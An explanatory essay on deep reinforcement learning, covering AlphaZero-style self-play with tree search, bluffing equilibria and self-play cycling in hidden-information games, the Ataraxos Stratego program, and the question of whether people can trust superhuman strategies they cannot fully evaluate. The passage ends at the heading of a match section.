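# Superhuman strategies learned by deep reinforcement learning, and why they are hard to trust outside games

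## Deep reinforcement learning and the problem of trusting its strategies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and adjusting to the results. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program learns in a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Researchers developed much of the method on board games and video games, where each trial takes few resources and the rules determine who has won. In several of these games, the resulting programs play better than the best people, and strong players have often thought the programs' choices were mistakes. Organisations that plan operations or set prices would like to use such strategies too, but they would have to decide whether to act on advice that looks wrong and that nobody can fully check.

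### The learning loop

An agent (the learning program) acts in an environment that is always in some state. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the cycle repeats. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2026) defines this as a Markov decision process with five parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Even chess fits this a little loosely, because its repetition rules depend on earlier positions.

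Noughts and crosses makes a convenient example. The state is the board when it is the agent's turn, an action is a mark in an empty square, and the opponent's reply counts as part of the environment. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

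$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts as 0.729. For board games γ is usually 1, because a late win is as good as an early one. The value of a state under a policy is the average return the agent would get from that state by following the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives essentially the same definition.

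The agent starts out knowing none of these values. It can set them all to 0 and correct them as it plays, with a rule called temporal-difference learning:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = (1-\alpha)\,V_{\text{old}}(s) + \alpha\,(r + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s'))$$

The new estimate mixes the old one with the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state, s′. The learning rate α sets how much the new result counts. Take α = 0.1 and γ = 1, and suppose that in three games in a row the agent passes through board A, then board B, and from B completes its row. The value of B rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. The value of A stays at 0 in the first game, because B's value was still 0 when the agent reached it, and then rises to 0.01 and 0.028. Credit for the win spreads back to the earlier moves that led to it, without a teacher telling the agent that A was a good board to reach.

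The best attainable values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \,\}$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward from its best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action can lead to. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate so far would never learn about the others, so it also has to explore. In a common scheme, it takes the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Exploring lets an agent find moves that no person has shown it. Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, needs examples labeled with the right answers, whereas a reinforcement learner produces its own examples by acting.

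A table of values is enough for noughts and crosses, because nine squares with three possible contents allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. A Go board has 361 points, and 3³⁶¹ is a number with 173 digits. No computer can hold a table that large, so a neural network replaces it. The network takes a state as input and outputs a value or a set of action probabilities, and training adjusts its weights instead of table entries. Because there are vastly fewer weights than states, the network also returns an answer for boards that never came up in training, by treating them like boards that did. Plaat says that it assigns an unseen state to "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class", and much of the difficulty of trusting the network is that this value or class may not be appropriate. A table is also easier to correct, because a person can look up the entry for one board and change it, whereas a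 network uses the same weights for an enormous number of boards, and nobody can read a plan from any single weight.

### Superhuman, strategic, non-intuitive

A program is superhuman at a task if it is reliably better than the best human players under stated conditions, such as a fixed set of rules and a time limit. Such a program can still handle some positions badly.

In a strategic problem, the value of a choice depends on a long series of later choices and on other parties who have their own aims and react. Chess and setting a price against a competitor are both strategic problems. Finding a tumour in an X-ray image may be difficult, but it is not strategic, because the tumour does not react to the search.

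A strategy is non-intuitive if competent experts would not propose it and cannot readily judge it when they see it. Experts would not have thought of many good moves, but see the point as soon as someone plays them. These moves meet only the first condition and pose no special problem of trust.

### Trust and reliability

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while reliability is a property of the system itself, though people speak of the two as if they were much the same. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the American standards institute, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, under which a reliable item does what is required of it, without failing, for a stated length of time and in stated conditions. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on AI in a situation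 that involves risk and uncertainty. Reliance is the act itself, and either can occur without the other, for instance when an operator trusts an automatic system but has no time to switch it on.

People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people working with automatic equipment. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's real capability.

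In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that trust always concerns a particular "contract", meaning a stated thing that the system is supposed to do in a stated context. Someone may reasonably trust a policy to win most of its games but not to avoid a ruinous loss. They also argue that trust is warranted only if the system's real capability causes it. To check this, they propose a thought experiment that could also be run in practice, in which one measures how much people trust the system, secretly makes the system worse, and measures their trust again. If trust does not change, something other than the system's capability was causing it. They cite a case in which the interface of a medical tool raised doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

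One source of warranted trust, on their account, is the system's reasoning, if the user understands it and finds that it matches what he or she already considers good reasoning on the matter. The other is the system's behaviour under evaluation, if the test cases resemble those in which the user will depend on it.

### The argument of 2020

In a 2020 position paper, Andrulis and colleagues argued that neither source is available for superhuman strategies. Their argument has five premises.

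1. Deep reinforcement learning can find strategies that go beyond human ability.
2. Such strategies are non-intuitive.
3. Real strategic settings rarely allow a representative test of performance.
4. Trust must therefore rest on transparency, that is, on people being able to understand what the system is doing and why.
5. Present methods of explanation do not reach the level of strategy.

If all five hold, people have no good grounds for trusting such a system where it would be most useful, and the remedy is a better kind of explanation. Andrulis and colleagues want explanations at the level of the domain, in terms of plans, risks and likely replies, that a specialist in the field can use without knowing any machine learning. They list four requirements for such explanations. In NIST's vocabulary, this is closer to "interpretability", which concerns what an output means for the system's purpose,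 than to "explainability", which concerns the mechanism that produced it.

They pair explainability with robustness, the ability to keep performing well when circumstances change. A system can have either without the other. A small decision tree, for example, can be easy to read and still fail as soon as the market turns. The two are connected because someone who cannot test a strategy under new circumstances has to judge in some other way whether it would survive them, and knowing what the strategy depends on helps. If a plan works only as long as the opponent never attacks on one side, an expert who learns this can say whether the assumption is safe. NIST makes the similar but more general point that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is difficult to find out whether an opaque system is.

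The paper contains no experiments, and some of its authors worked at a company that develops AI, which has an interest in people trusting AI products. These facts don't make the argument wrong, but they mean that support for each premise has to come from elsewhere, and the premises are not all of the same kind.

The claim that deep reinforcement learning can exceed human strategy is empirical and the easiest to check, because the program can play the best people. The claim would be weakened if strong players started to win once they had time to study the program, or if its advantage vanished when both sides got the same information and the same time to think. Either result would suggest that the conditions of the match produced the advantage. Even a real advantage may not extend beyond games, which have exact rules and an undisputed winner. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward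 as a single number for each step, and outside games someone has to choose that number. A policy may be superhuman at maximising it and still be useless to a person who wanted something slightly different.

Andrulis and colleagues treat superhuman strategies as non-intuitive by definition, which seems too strong. A program could beat every human by playing ordinary good moves and never getting tired, and an expert could then easily follow each of its decisions. The claim is therefore empirical, and a blind test could check it by mixing the program's moves with those of strong humans and asking experts which they would have proposed and how good they think each one is. If they do as well on the program's moves as on the human ones, the claim fails for that game. The claim may also go out of date, because a move that baffled experts can be in the textbooks a few years later. Plaat mentions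 that Go players now study the games of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Whether a representative test is possible depends on the domain. According to Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, an evaluation assumes that the data represent the process they come from, that this process hardly changes over time, and that the measure captures what the user needs. All of these assumptions are doubtful for a military campaign or a corporate takeover, which happens once, against opponents who adapt. The usual substitute is a simulator, and the test is then only as good as the simulator. The premise that no representative test is available is weakest where decisions are frequent, low-stakes and reversible, because an organisation can try the strategy and record how often it works. Records from actual use are the most realistic evidence, though nobody controls which situations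 they include. Refuting the premise for a given field would require showing that test results had predicted results in use, including in the rare situations where failure does serious harm.

Unlike the others, the step from "we cannot test it" to "we must understand it" is an inference, and it is the weakest of the five. It assumes that trust can rest only on performance tests or transparency, which leaves out, for example, a mathematical guarantee or a separate safeguard that limits what the policy can do. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the strategies are non-intuitive. According to Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, understanding a system's reasoning produces warranted trust only if the reasoning agrees with what the user already takes to be sound, and the reasoning behind a non-intuitive strategy does not. An expert who understood such a strategy perfectly might confidently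 and wrongly conclude that it was bad. The agreement can, however, be at a coarser level. A patient need not follow the studies that a doctor cites, but only see that they are respectable and support the advice. Similarly, an expert might dislike the look of a move but accept the forecast of the opponent's replies behind it. This requires an explanation at a level where the user can agree with the reasoning.

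An explanation may exist but not be found in time. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer knows N concepts, K of which the listener also knows, and tries them until a shared one turns up from which a chain leads to the thing to be explained. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of tries is N/(K + 1). With 1,000 concepts, that is 10 tries if 99 are shared, 100 if 9 are shared, and 500 if only one is. Each failed try also gives both sides reason to think they share less than they had hoped, so they may rationally give up even though a chain exists. The model makes explanation easier by assuming that everyone is honest and that the listener accepts a chain of any length. The result is theoretical, with no experiment on people to support it, and nobody can count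 the concepts an expert knows. Still, one would expect little common ground when a strategy is far from human practice. Truong and colleagues conclude that trust must then sometimes replace explanation, which they regret because a person who merely trusts advice cannot adapt it when the situation changes.

The claim that a strategy that cannot be tested must be transparent to be trusted therefore needs its own evidence. The manipulation check would supply some. Researchers would give explanations to one of two groups of experts, degrade the system without telling either group, and see whose reliance on it drops. If the group without explanations adjusts just as well, transparency was not necessary, and if the group with explanations fails to adjust, it was not sufficient.

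The premise about present methods of explanation is an empirical claim about the research of 2020, and one good method would overturn it. The field has grown a great deal since then. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2026, runs to 88 pages and covers methods made for reinforcement learning as well as methods borrowed from the explanation of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It also devotes a section to what the field still needs. The number of methods doesn't show whether the premise still holds. An experiment would count against it if specialists who know no machine learning received an explanation of a learned strategy and then predicted its next decisions, or caught its errors, better than equally good specialists who saw only the decisions.

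## How self-play with search finds moves outside human practice

Board games provide the clearest evidence for Andrulis and colleagues' first premise, that deep reinforcement learning can find strategies beyond human ability. The best-known programs are AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, all from the AI company DeepMind. They combine neural networks with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. AlphaZero, the last of the three, is the most general because the same algorithm learns Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

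### The AlphaZero loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as a function with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here s is the board position and θ is the network's weights. The network outputs a policy **p**, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value v, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win for the player to move. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

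Before each move, the program runs simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero's training) from the current position, the root of the search tree, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases. In selection, the program follows moves down through the positions already in the tree. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree (expansion) and gets a value for it from the network (evaluation). In backup, it carries that value back along the path and updates the average for every move.

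The selection rule decides where the simulations go. At each position, the program follows the move with the largest score, in the form that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017):

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through move a. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have taken the move, and the sum under the root sign is the total number of visits to all the moves b available in s. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The term after the plus sign is a bonus that grows with the prior and shrinks with each visit to the move. If a move gets no visits, its bonus slowly rises as visits to the other moves accumulate. The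 early simulations therefore follow the network's probabilities, and the later ones go mostly to the moves with the highest average values.

When the simulations are over, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities, written **π**. A move that received 600 of 800 visits normally gets 0.75. In a match the program plays the most visited move, while in training it draws moves at random in these proportions, so that the games differ. (AlphaGo Zero did this for the first 30 moves of each training game and then switched to the most visited move.)

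The search probabilities usually pick out much stronger moves than the network's own. In a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran between Go programs, AlphaGo Zero scored a rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone, always playing its most probable move, scored 3,055. On this scale, a gap of 200 points means the stronger side wins about 75% of the time. An explanation of one of AlphaGo Zero's moves would therefore have to cover what the search found as well as what the network contains.

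The other ingredient is the result. The program plays both sides of a game to the end, and the rules determine the outcome z, which is −1, 0 or 1 from the point of view of the player to move. Each position goes into the training data together with its search probabilities and the final result. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

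The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term sums −π log p over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search probabilities. The third term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant λ (written c in the papers, but c is already the exploration constant here). This term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its own games.

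The new network then guides the next searches, which improve on its probabilities again. The training problems also get harder at a suitable pace, because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum and considers it the reason self-play trained AlphaGo Zero in days, when AlphaGo had needed weeks or months.

### How a neglected move gets its chance

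Suppose that the network gives some move a prior of 0.0001, one in ten thousand, and that another move leads with an average value of 0.52. To keep the numbers easy to read, let values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program also needs a default value for moves that it has not yet tried, and programs differ in how they set it. Take 0.45 here, and 1.5 for the exploration constant. After N visits to the other moves, the neglected move has a score of

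$$0.45 + 1.5 \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{N}$$

This passes 0.52 when √N reaches 0.07/0.00015, or about 467, which takes about 218,000 visits. The calculation ignores the leader's own bonus, which is still about 0.003 at that point if the leader has a prior of 0.9 and nearly all the visits. Including the bonus delays the first try to about 235,000 visits.

Now suppose that the first simulation of the move, at 218,000 visits, returns a value of 0.60. The move's bonus halves, because 1 + N(s,a) has gone from 1 to 2, but its score is now 0.60 + 0.035 = 0.635, so the next simulation takes it again. The bonus soon hardly matters, since 0.60 is already higher than 0.52. Almost every simulation now goes through this move, unless the search finds replies that lower its average. The program still wouldn't play it immediately, because it plays the most visited move, and this one needs roughly another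 218,000 simulations to catch up.

If the first try returns 0.40 instead, the score falls to 0.435 and the search doesn't try the move again until the total reaches about 2.6 million visits, so one poor evaluation can make it miss a good move.

These figures depend a good deal on the exploration constant. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), a study of AlphaZero's successor MuZero, uses a constant that starts at 1.25 and grows with the logarithm of the number of visits. Using that rule with the other numbers unchanged, the search first tries the move after about 66,000 visits.

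AlphaZero could reach either number in a match, since it examined about 60,000 chess positions per second and would need less than four seconds for 218,000. In training, however, the search stops after 800 simulations, or 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero. After 1,600 visits, the neglected move's bonus is only 0.006, and no simulation tries it. Its search probability is then 0, and training lowers its prior further. Without some outside disturbance, this cycle would repeat, and the program would keep rejecting the move without ever having searched it.

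The disturbance is random noise at the root. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the prior of each move in the current position was

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

where the η are random numbers that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution whose setting for Go, 0.03, concentrates most of the total on a few moves. Say that in one search the neglected move happens to get η = 0.02. Its prior rises to about 0.005, and its first try comes after about 85 visits, or about 290 if one counts the leader's bonus. Both are well within 1,600. If the move again returns 0.60 and the value holds up, it finishes with roughly 1,100 of the 1,600 visits. The network, which had given it a probability of 0.0001, now has a training example with a target of almost 0.7. After enough examples like this one, the network proposes the move itself, and later searches no longer need the luck.

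Noise does not help the search find a good move whose first evaluation is poor. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on the open-source program KataGo, reports informal tests in which the search left such moves undiscovered. KataGo therefore gives every root move that the search has tried a minimum number of visits. This minimum grows with the square root of the product of the move's prior and the total number of visits. In the example, it reaches about four visits by the end of the search. Most moves tried because of noise are bad, so KataGo then removes the extra visits from the training target.

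### From human games to the rules alone

The first AlphaGo, by contrast, learned from human games as well as self-play. According to Plaat, its developers trained one policy network on 160,000 games between strong players and then refined it through self-play. They also trained a value network on 30 million self-play positions, and a second, faster policy network to play simulated games to the end. The priors in AlphaGo's search thus came from human practice, so a move that strong players would almost never choose began with a tiny prior, much like the one in the example.

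AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and trained without human games. DeepMind's engineers gave it the rules, the scoring method, the shape of the board and the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. They also tuned its search settings. "Without human knowledge" in the paper's title therefore means without human knowledge of how to play well. AlphaZero stopped using symmetry, which chess and shogi lack, and learned to predict the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. It also updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it beat the old one in more than 55% of 400 trial games.

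| Program | Learned from | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Human games, then self-play | Top professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | Self-play only | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | Self-play only | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
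| AlphaZero, chess, 2018 | Self-play only | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi, 2018 | Self-play only | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2018 | Self-play only | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% |

The 2018 results come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Stockfish and Elmo were conventional champion programs, with evaluation rules that people had written and tuned over many years. In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero had won 28 games against Stockfish, drawn 72 and lost none, but each side had only one minute per move. The later match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero won again. It also beat a newer Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, and it beat Stockfish even when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The programs run on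 different kinds of chips, so the comparison can't be equal in every respect, but AlphaZero's advantage does not seem to depend on one set of conditions.

AlphaZero needed to examine only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, which searched 60 million, because its network directs the search towards a few promising lines. Silver and colleagues suggest a second reason in the 2017 paper. A conventional chess search assumes that each side plays its best move, so a single large evaluation error can carry through to the root of the search tree. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so its network's errors tend to cancel out.

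AlphaZero's short training time can be misleading because it played so many games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, while 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated its games. It played 44 million chess games in nine hours, so at a steady rate it would have played nearly 20 million before overtaking Stockfish.

All the opponents of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in the table were programs. For Go, the evidence that they are superhuman is therefore indirect: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. Indirect comparisons can exaggerate a program's strength. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues included games against human champions in their ratings because the numbers would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". But AlphaGo Zero also beat another program that had defeated human champions, 89–11, and with margins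 this large it is very probably stronger than the best human players under ordinary match conditions.

It is less clear how much the human games held AlphaGo back. Silver and colleagues argue that human data may limit a program's strength, and AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master fits this. But Master also used hand-designed features and simulated games, which Zero did not, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. The 2016 AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games, still startled Go players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol.

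### Corner sequences found and dropped

Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board, which people have refined over a very long time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reprints comments from a 2020 interview with David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki that people play, and later began to replace some with its own versions that nobody knew. He named the knight's move pincer as one that lost favour. Professionals then studied the new sequences, which have become normal in top-level play.

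The published evidence is narrower but supports the same conclusion. Silver and colleagues plotted how often particular corner sequences appeared over the three-day training run. They showed that AlphaGo Zero found five human joseki, or standard corner sequences, but did not show that it found them all. After 10 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was a weak one. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play often, and the program later preferred a new variation. AlphaGo Zero did not always learn things in the same order as humans. Beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but the program mastered them only late in training.

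In chess, AlphaZero independently found the 12 most common human openings and played each frequently in training. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, deviating from it on the first move.

This mixture of human and unfamiliar moves is what one would expect from the loss function, which contains the result of the game and the outcome of the search but no term for resemblance to human play. During training, the program plays a human joseki more often as long as it does well against the current opponent, and less often once the search finds something better. Leaving human practice is neither penalized nor rewarded, so the program's play overlaps with human play wherever people had already found moves that work. Silver describes the process as a pile of millions of very small discoveries. Each new one has to improve on the program's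 present play. The margin of victory doesn't matter, since a Go game won by half a point has the same result, z, as one won by fifty.

In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted the move correctly 54.3% of the time, whereas the three-day AlphaGo Zero network gave its highest probability to the professional's move 49.0% of the time. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. The difference in agreement is only about five percentage points, however, and the larger network from the 40-day run agreed with professionals slightly more than the three-day network did, at 51.3%. Most disagreements can't be signs of superhuman insight, because even a network trained to imitate people fails to predict almost half of the moves.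 Many Go positions presumably have several good moves.

Self-play with search found moves outside human practice, but much of what it found was a rediscovery of human practice. This is mixed evidence for the second premise, that superhuman strategies are non-intuitive.

### What self-play leaves unexplored

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its 40-day run, each capped at 722 moves. Those games therefore contained at most about 21 billion positions, a tiny fraction of those possible in Go. In all other positions, its strength depends on how well the network generalises and on what the search can correct during play.

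The positions it met were not a random sample either, because its own play led to them. If the network wrongly gives a low value to some type of position, both sides avoid it, so few games pass through it and the training data does little to correct the error. Noise at the root of the search helps with single moves but much less with plans that need several unlikely moves in a row. If noise gives each of three such moves a one-in-a-hundred chance, all three occur together about once in a million attempts, unless the value already rises after the first. The search has a similar limitation because it leaves moves out on purpose. Plaat contrasts it with traditional chess search, which tries to cover every move because a harmless-looking one can begin a deep attack.

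One remedy is to start training games from different positions, as Go-Exploit does in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023). Adding KataGo's forced visits or randomly varying the length of the searches made Go-Exploit learn still more from the same amount of play. The result, which the paper calls "not definitive", suggests that choosing better starting positions and looking harder at neglected moves solve partly different problems.

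Self-play struggles most to remove weaknesses that both players share. The result z records only which of two copies of the same program won. If both copies misjudge a position in the same way, neither exploits the other's mistake, and the training loss can be low while the error remains. KataGo learns by the same kind of self-play, and its developers added protections against some known weaknesses, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained specifically to defeat it have succeeded.

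The method also needs more information than is available in many real problems. Each simulation starts from the exact current position and uses the exact rules to compute the result of each move. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's approach as most directly suited to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. A poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards, so the search has no single known position to start from.

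## How agents learn to play with hidden information

A program that can't see the opponent's cards could estimate the probability of each possible hand and choose the action with the best average result, but these probabilities depend on how the opponent plays, which in turn depends on how the opponent expects the program to play. A chess move is equally good however often the player makes it, but a bluff in poker earns more if the player seldom bluffs, because opponents then fold more often. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision depends partly on what the player would have done with other hidden information.

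### Why a good bettor bluffs at random

In a simple poker game, two players compete for a pot of 1 unit. The bettor holds either a winning hand or a worthless one, and only the bettor knows which. The caller's hand beats the worthless hand but loses to the winning one. If the bettor checks (does not bet), both players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets 1 unit, the caller either folds and gives up the pot or pays 1 unit to see the bettor's cards.

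Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. Folding gives the caller 0. Calling gains 2 units against a bluff, the pot plus the bet, and otherwise loses 1, so on average it brings

$$2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$$

For a bet the size of the pot, the caller's expected gain from calling is 0 when q, the share of bets that are bluffs, is one third, so calling and folding do equally well. If q is lower, the caller should always fold, and if it is higher, the caller should always call. The right share of bluffs for a bet of s times the pot is s/(1 + 2s), which is a quarter for a bet of half the pot and two fifths for a bet of twice the pot.

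The caller also has to mix calls and folds. A bluff gains 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, so it breaks even when the caller calls half the time.

Suppose the bettor holds the winner in 4 of 12 hands and nothing in the other 8. The bettor should bet all 4 winners and 2 of the empty hands. If the caller always folds, the bettor wins six 1-unit pots. If the caller always calls, the bettor gains 2 units four times and loses 1 unit twice, which also totals 6 units. The bettor averages half a unit per hand whatever the caller does. A bettor who never bluffed would average only a third of a unit against a caller who knew this and folded to every bet, and one who bet every hand would average nothing against a caller who always called. The bettor has to choose the 2 empty hands at random, because the caller could learn to recognise a pattern.

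This is an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees an average result that no opponent can reduce. It does not win as much as possible from a weak opponent. Against someone who always folds, betting every hand would earn one unit per hand, twice what the equilibrium strategy earns, but only until the opponent noticed.

With an empty hand, bluffing and checking both average 0 against the equilibrium caller, so neither is a mistake. An expert who watches one bluff fail therefore learns almost nothing about the bettor's skill. To judge it, the expert would need to know how often the bettor bluffs with empty hands, including those that are never shown. This makes a randomised strategy hard to assess even when each of its actions looks familiar. AlphaZero's rule of playing the most visited move in a match would also fail here, because the player would bluff with either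 every empty hand or none.

### Why self-play can cycle

Two programs that learn this game by playing each other may never settle on the equilibrium. If the bettor bluffs too much, the caller learns to call more. Bluffing then loses money, so the bettor learns to bluff less. The caller then learns to fold more, and bluffing becomes profitable again.

Let b be the probability of bluffing with an empty hand and c the probability of calling. With 4 winners in 12 hands, the equilibrium is b = 1/4 and c = 1/2. If each program changes its own probability in proportion to what the change would earn, then

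$$\frac{db}{dt} = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-c\right), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(b-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

Under these equations, the programs circle the equilibrium indefinitely without getting any closer. If they learn in separate steps, as real programs do, they drift slowly outwards. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) describes the same behaviour for two-player zero-sum games in general. The average of the policies over time approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy keeps circling it. This is a problem in deep reinforcement learning because developers normally keep the latest network.

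Regularised self-play adds a pull towards some reference policy. In the example, let the reference be to bluff half the time and call half the time, and let λ be the strength of the pull:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-c\right)+\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-b\right), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = \tfrac{4}{3}\left(b-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)+\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-c\right)$$

The circle becomes a spiral that closes in on a point near the correct one. With λ = 1, the programs settle at b = 0.34 and c = 0.62. About 40% of the bets are then bluffs, and a caller who noticed could call every time and cut the bettor's average from 0.5 to 0.44. With λ = 0.1, they settle at b = 0.251 and c = 0.519, which is almost correct, but they take ten times as long to get there. One solution is to start with a strong pull and weaken it during training.

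Another option is to move the reference. R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, uses a copy of the policy as the reference and periodically replaces it with a newer one. Savcı's method uses a running average of past policies. Either reference can become so outdated that it pulls the policy back to an old, exploitable version. With typical settings and references of equal average age, this happened in 10 of Savcı's 40 training runs with periodic copies and in none of the 40 with the running average. Over the whole range of settings, however, the two methods failed about equally often. The experiments used small games, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about which method to choose for a game like Stratego.

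### Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them on a 10-by-10 board. The opponent can see where the pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players learn what both pieces are, and normally the lower-ranking one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker. The search methods that worked in poker need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, and Sokota and colleagues say this ruled them out for Stratego.

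The program Ataraxos combines three neural networks with a search. The set-up network fills the starting squares one at a time, giving a probability for each type of piece based on the pieces already placed. The move network gives a probability for each legal move and predicts whether the game will end in a win, a loss or a draw. These two networks learn together from self-play, without human games. The set-up network supplies the starting boards, and the results adjust both networks.

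During training, Ataraxos uses the kind of pull described above, which draws its move network toward a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then moves it at random. The pull and the size of the move network's updates both decrease as training goes on. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too slowly left the program underdeveloped. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but lost its variety, stopped learning, and was often easy to exploit.

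The third network, the belief network, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It trains on games the finished program has played against itself, in which the true identities are recorded. From what a player can see, including which pieces have moved, threatened or retreated, it generates complete arrangements of the hidden pieces, producing likelier arrangements more often.

Suppose Ataraxos is evaluating an attack on an unidentified piece. It draws many possible arrangements from the belief network. In some, the target is a weak piece, and in others it is the highest-ranking piece, the Marshal. From each arrangement, the move network plays both sides for up to 40 moves, then estimates the game's result from the position it reaches. The program averages these estimates to get a value for the attack, and does the same for its other moves. It then uses the averages to adjust the move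 network's probabilities slightly, much as a training update would, and draws a move at random from the adjusted probabilities, so it doesn't always play the move with the highest average. In the version that played in matches, this took about 1.26 seconds per move on one graphics processor.

The adjustment has to be small. On the researchers' rating scale, the move network scored 2,095 alone and 2,218 with search. When they removed the penalty for straying from the move network's probabilities, the rating dropped to 1,733, far below the rating without search. The simulated opponent in the search is the move network itself, and an unrestrained search exploits that network's peculiarities, which other opponents don't share. When the researchers replaced the belief network's estimates with estimates based on an opponent who plays at random, the rating was 2,148, so a good part of the gain from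 search seems to come from guessing the pieces well. But the belief network's guesses are still based on an opponent who plays like Ataraxos. To help with opponents who play very differently, such as people, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the belief network during its training.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

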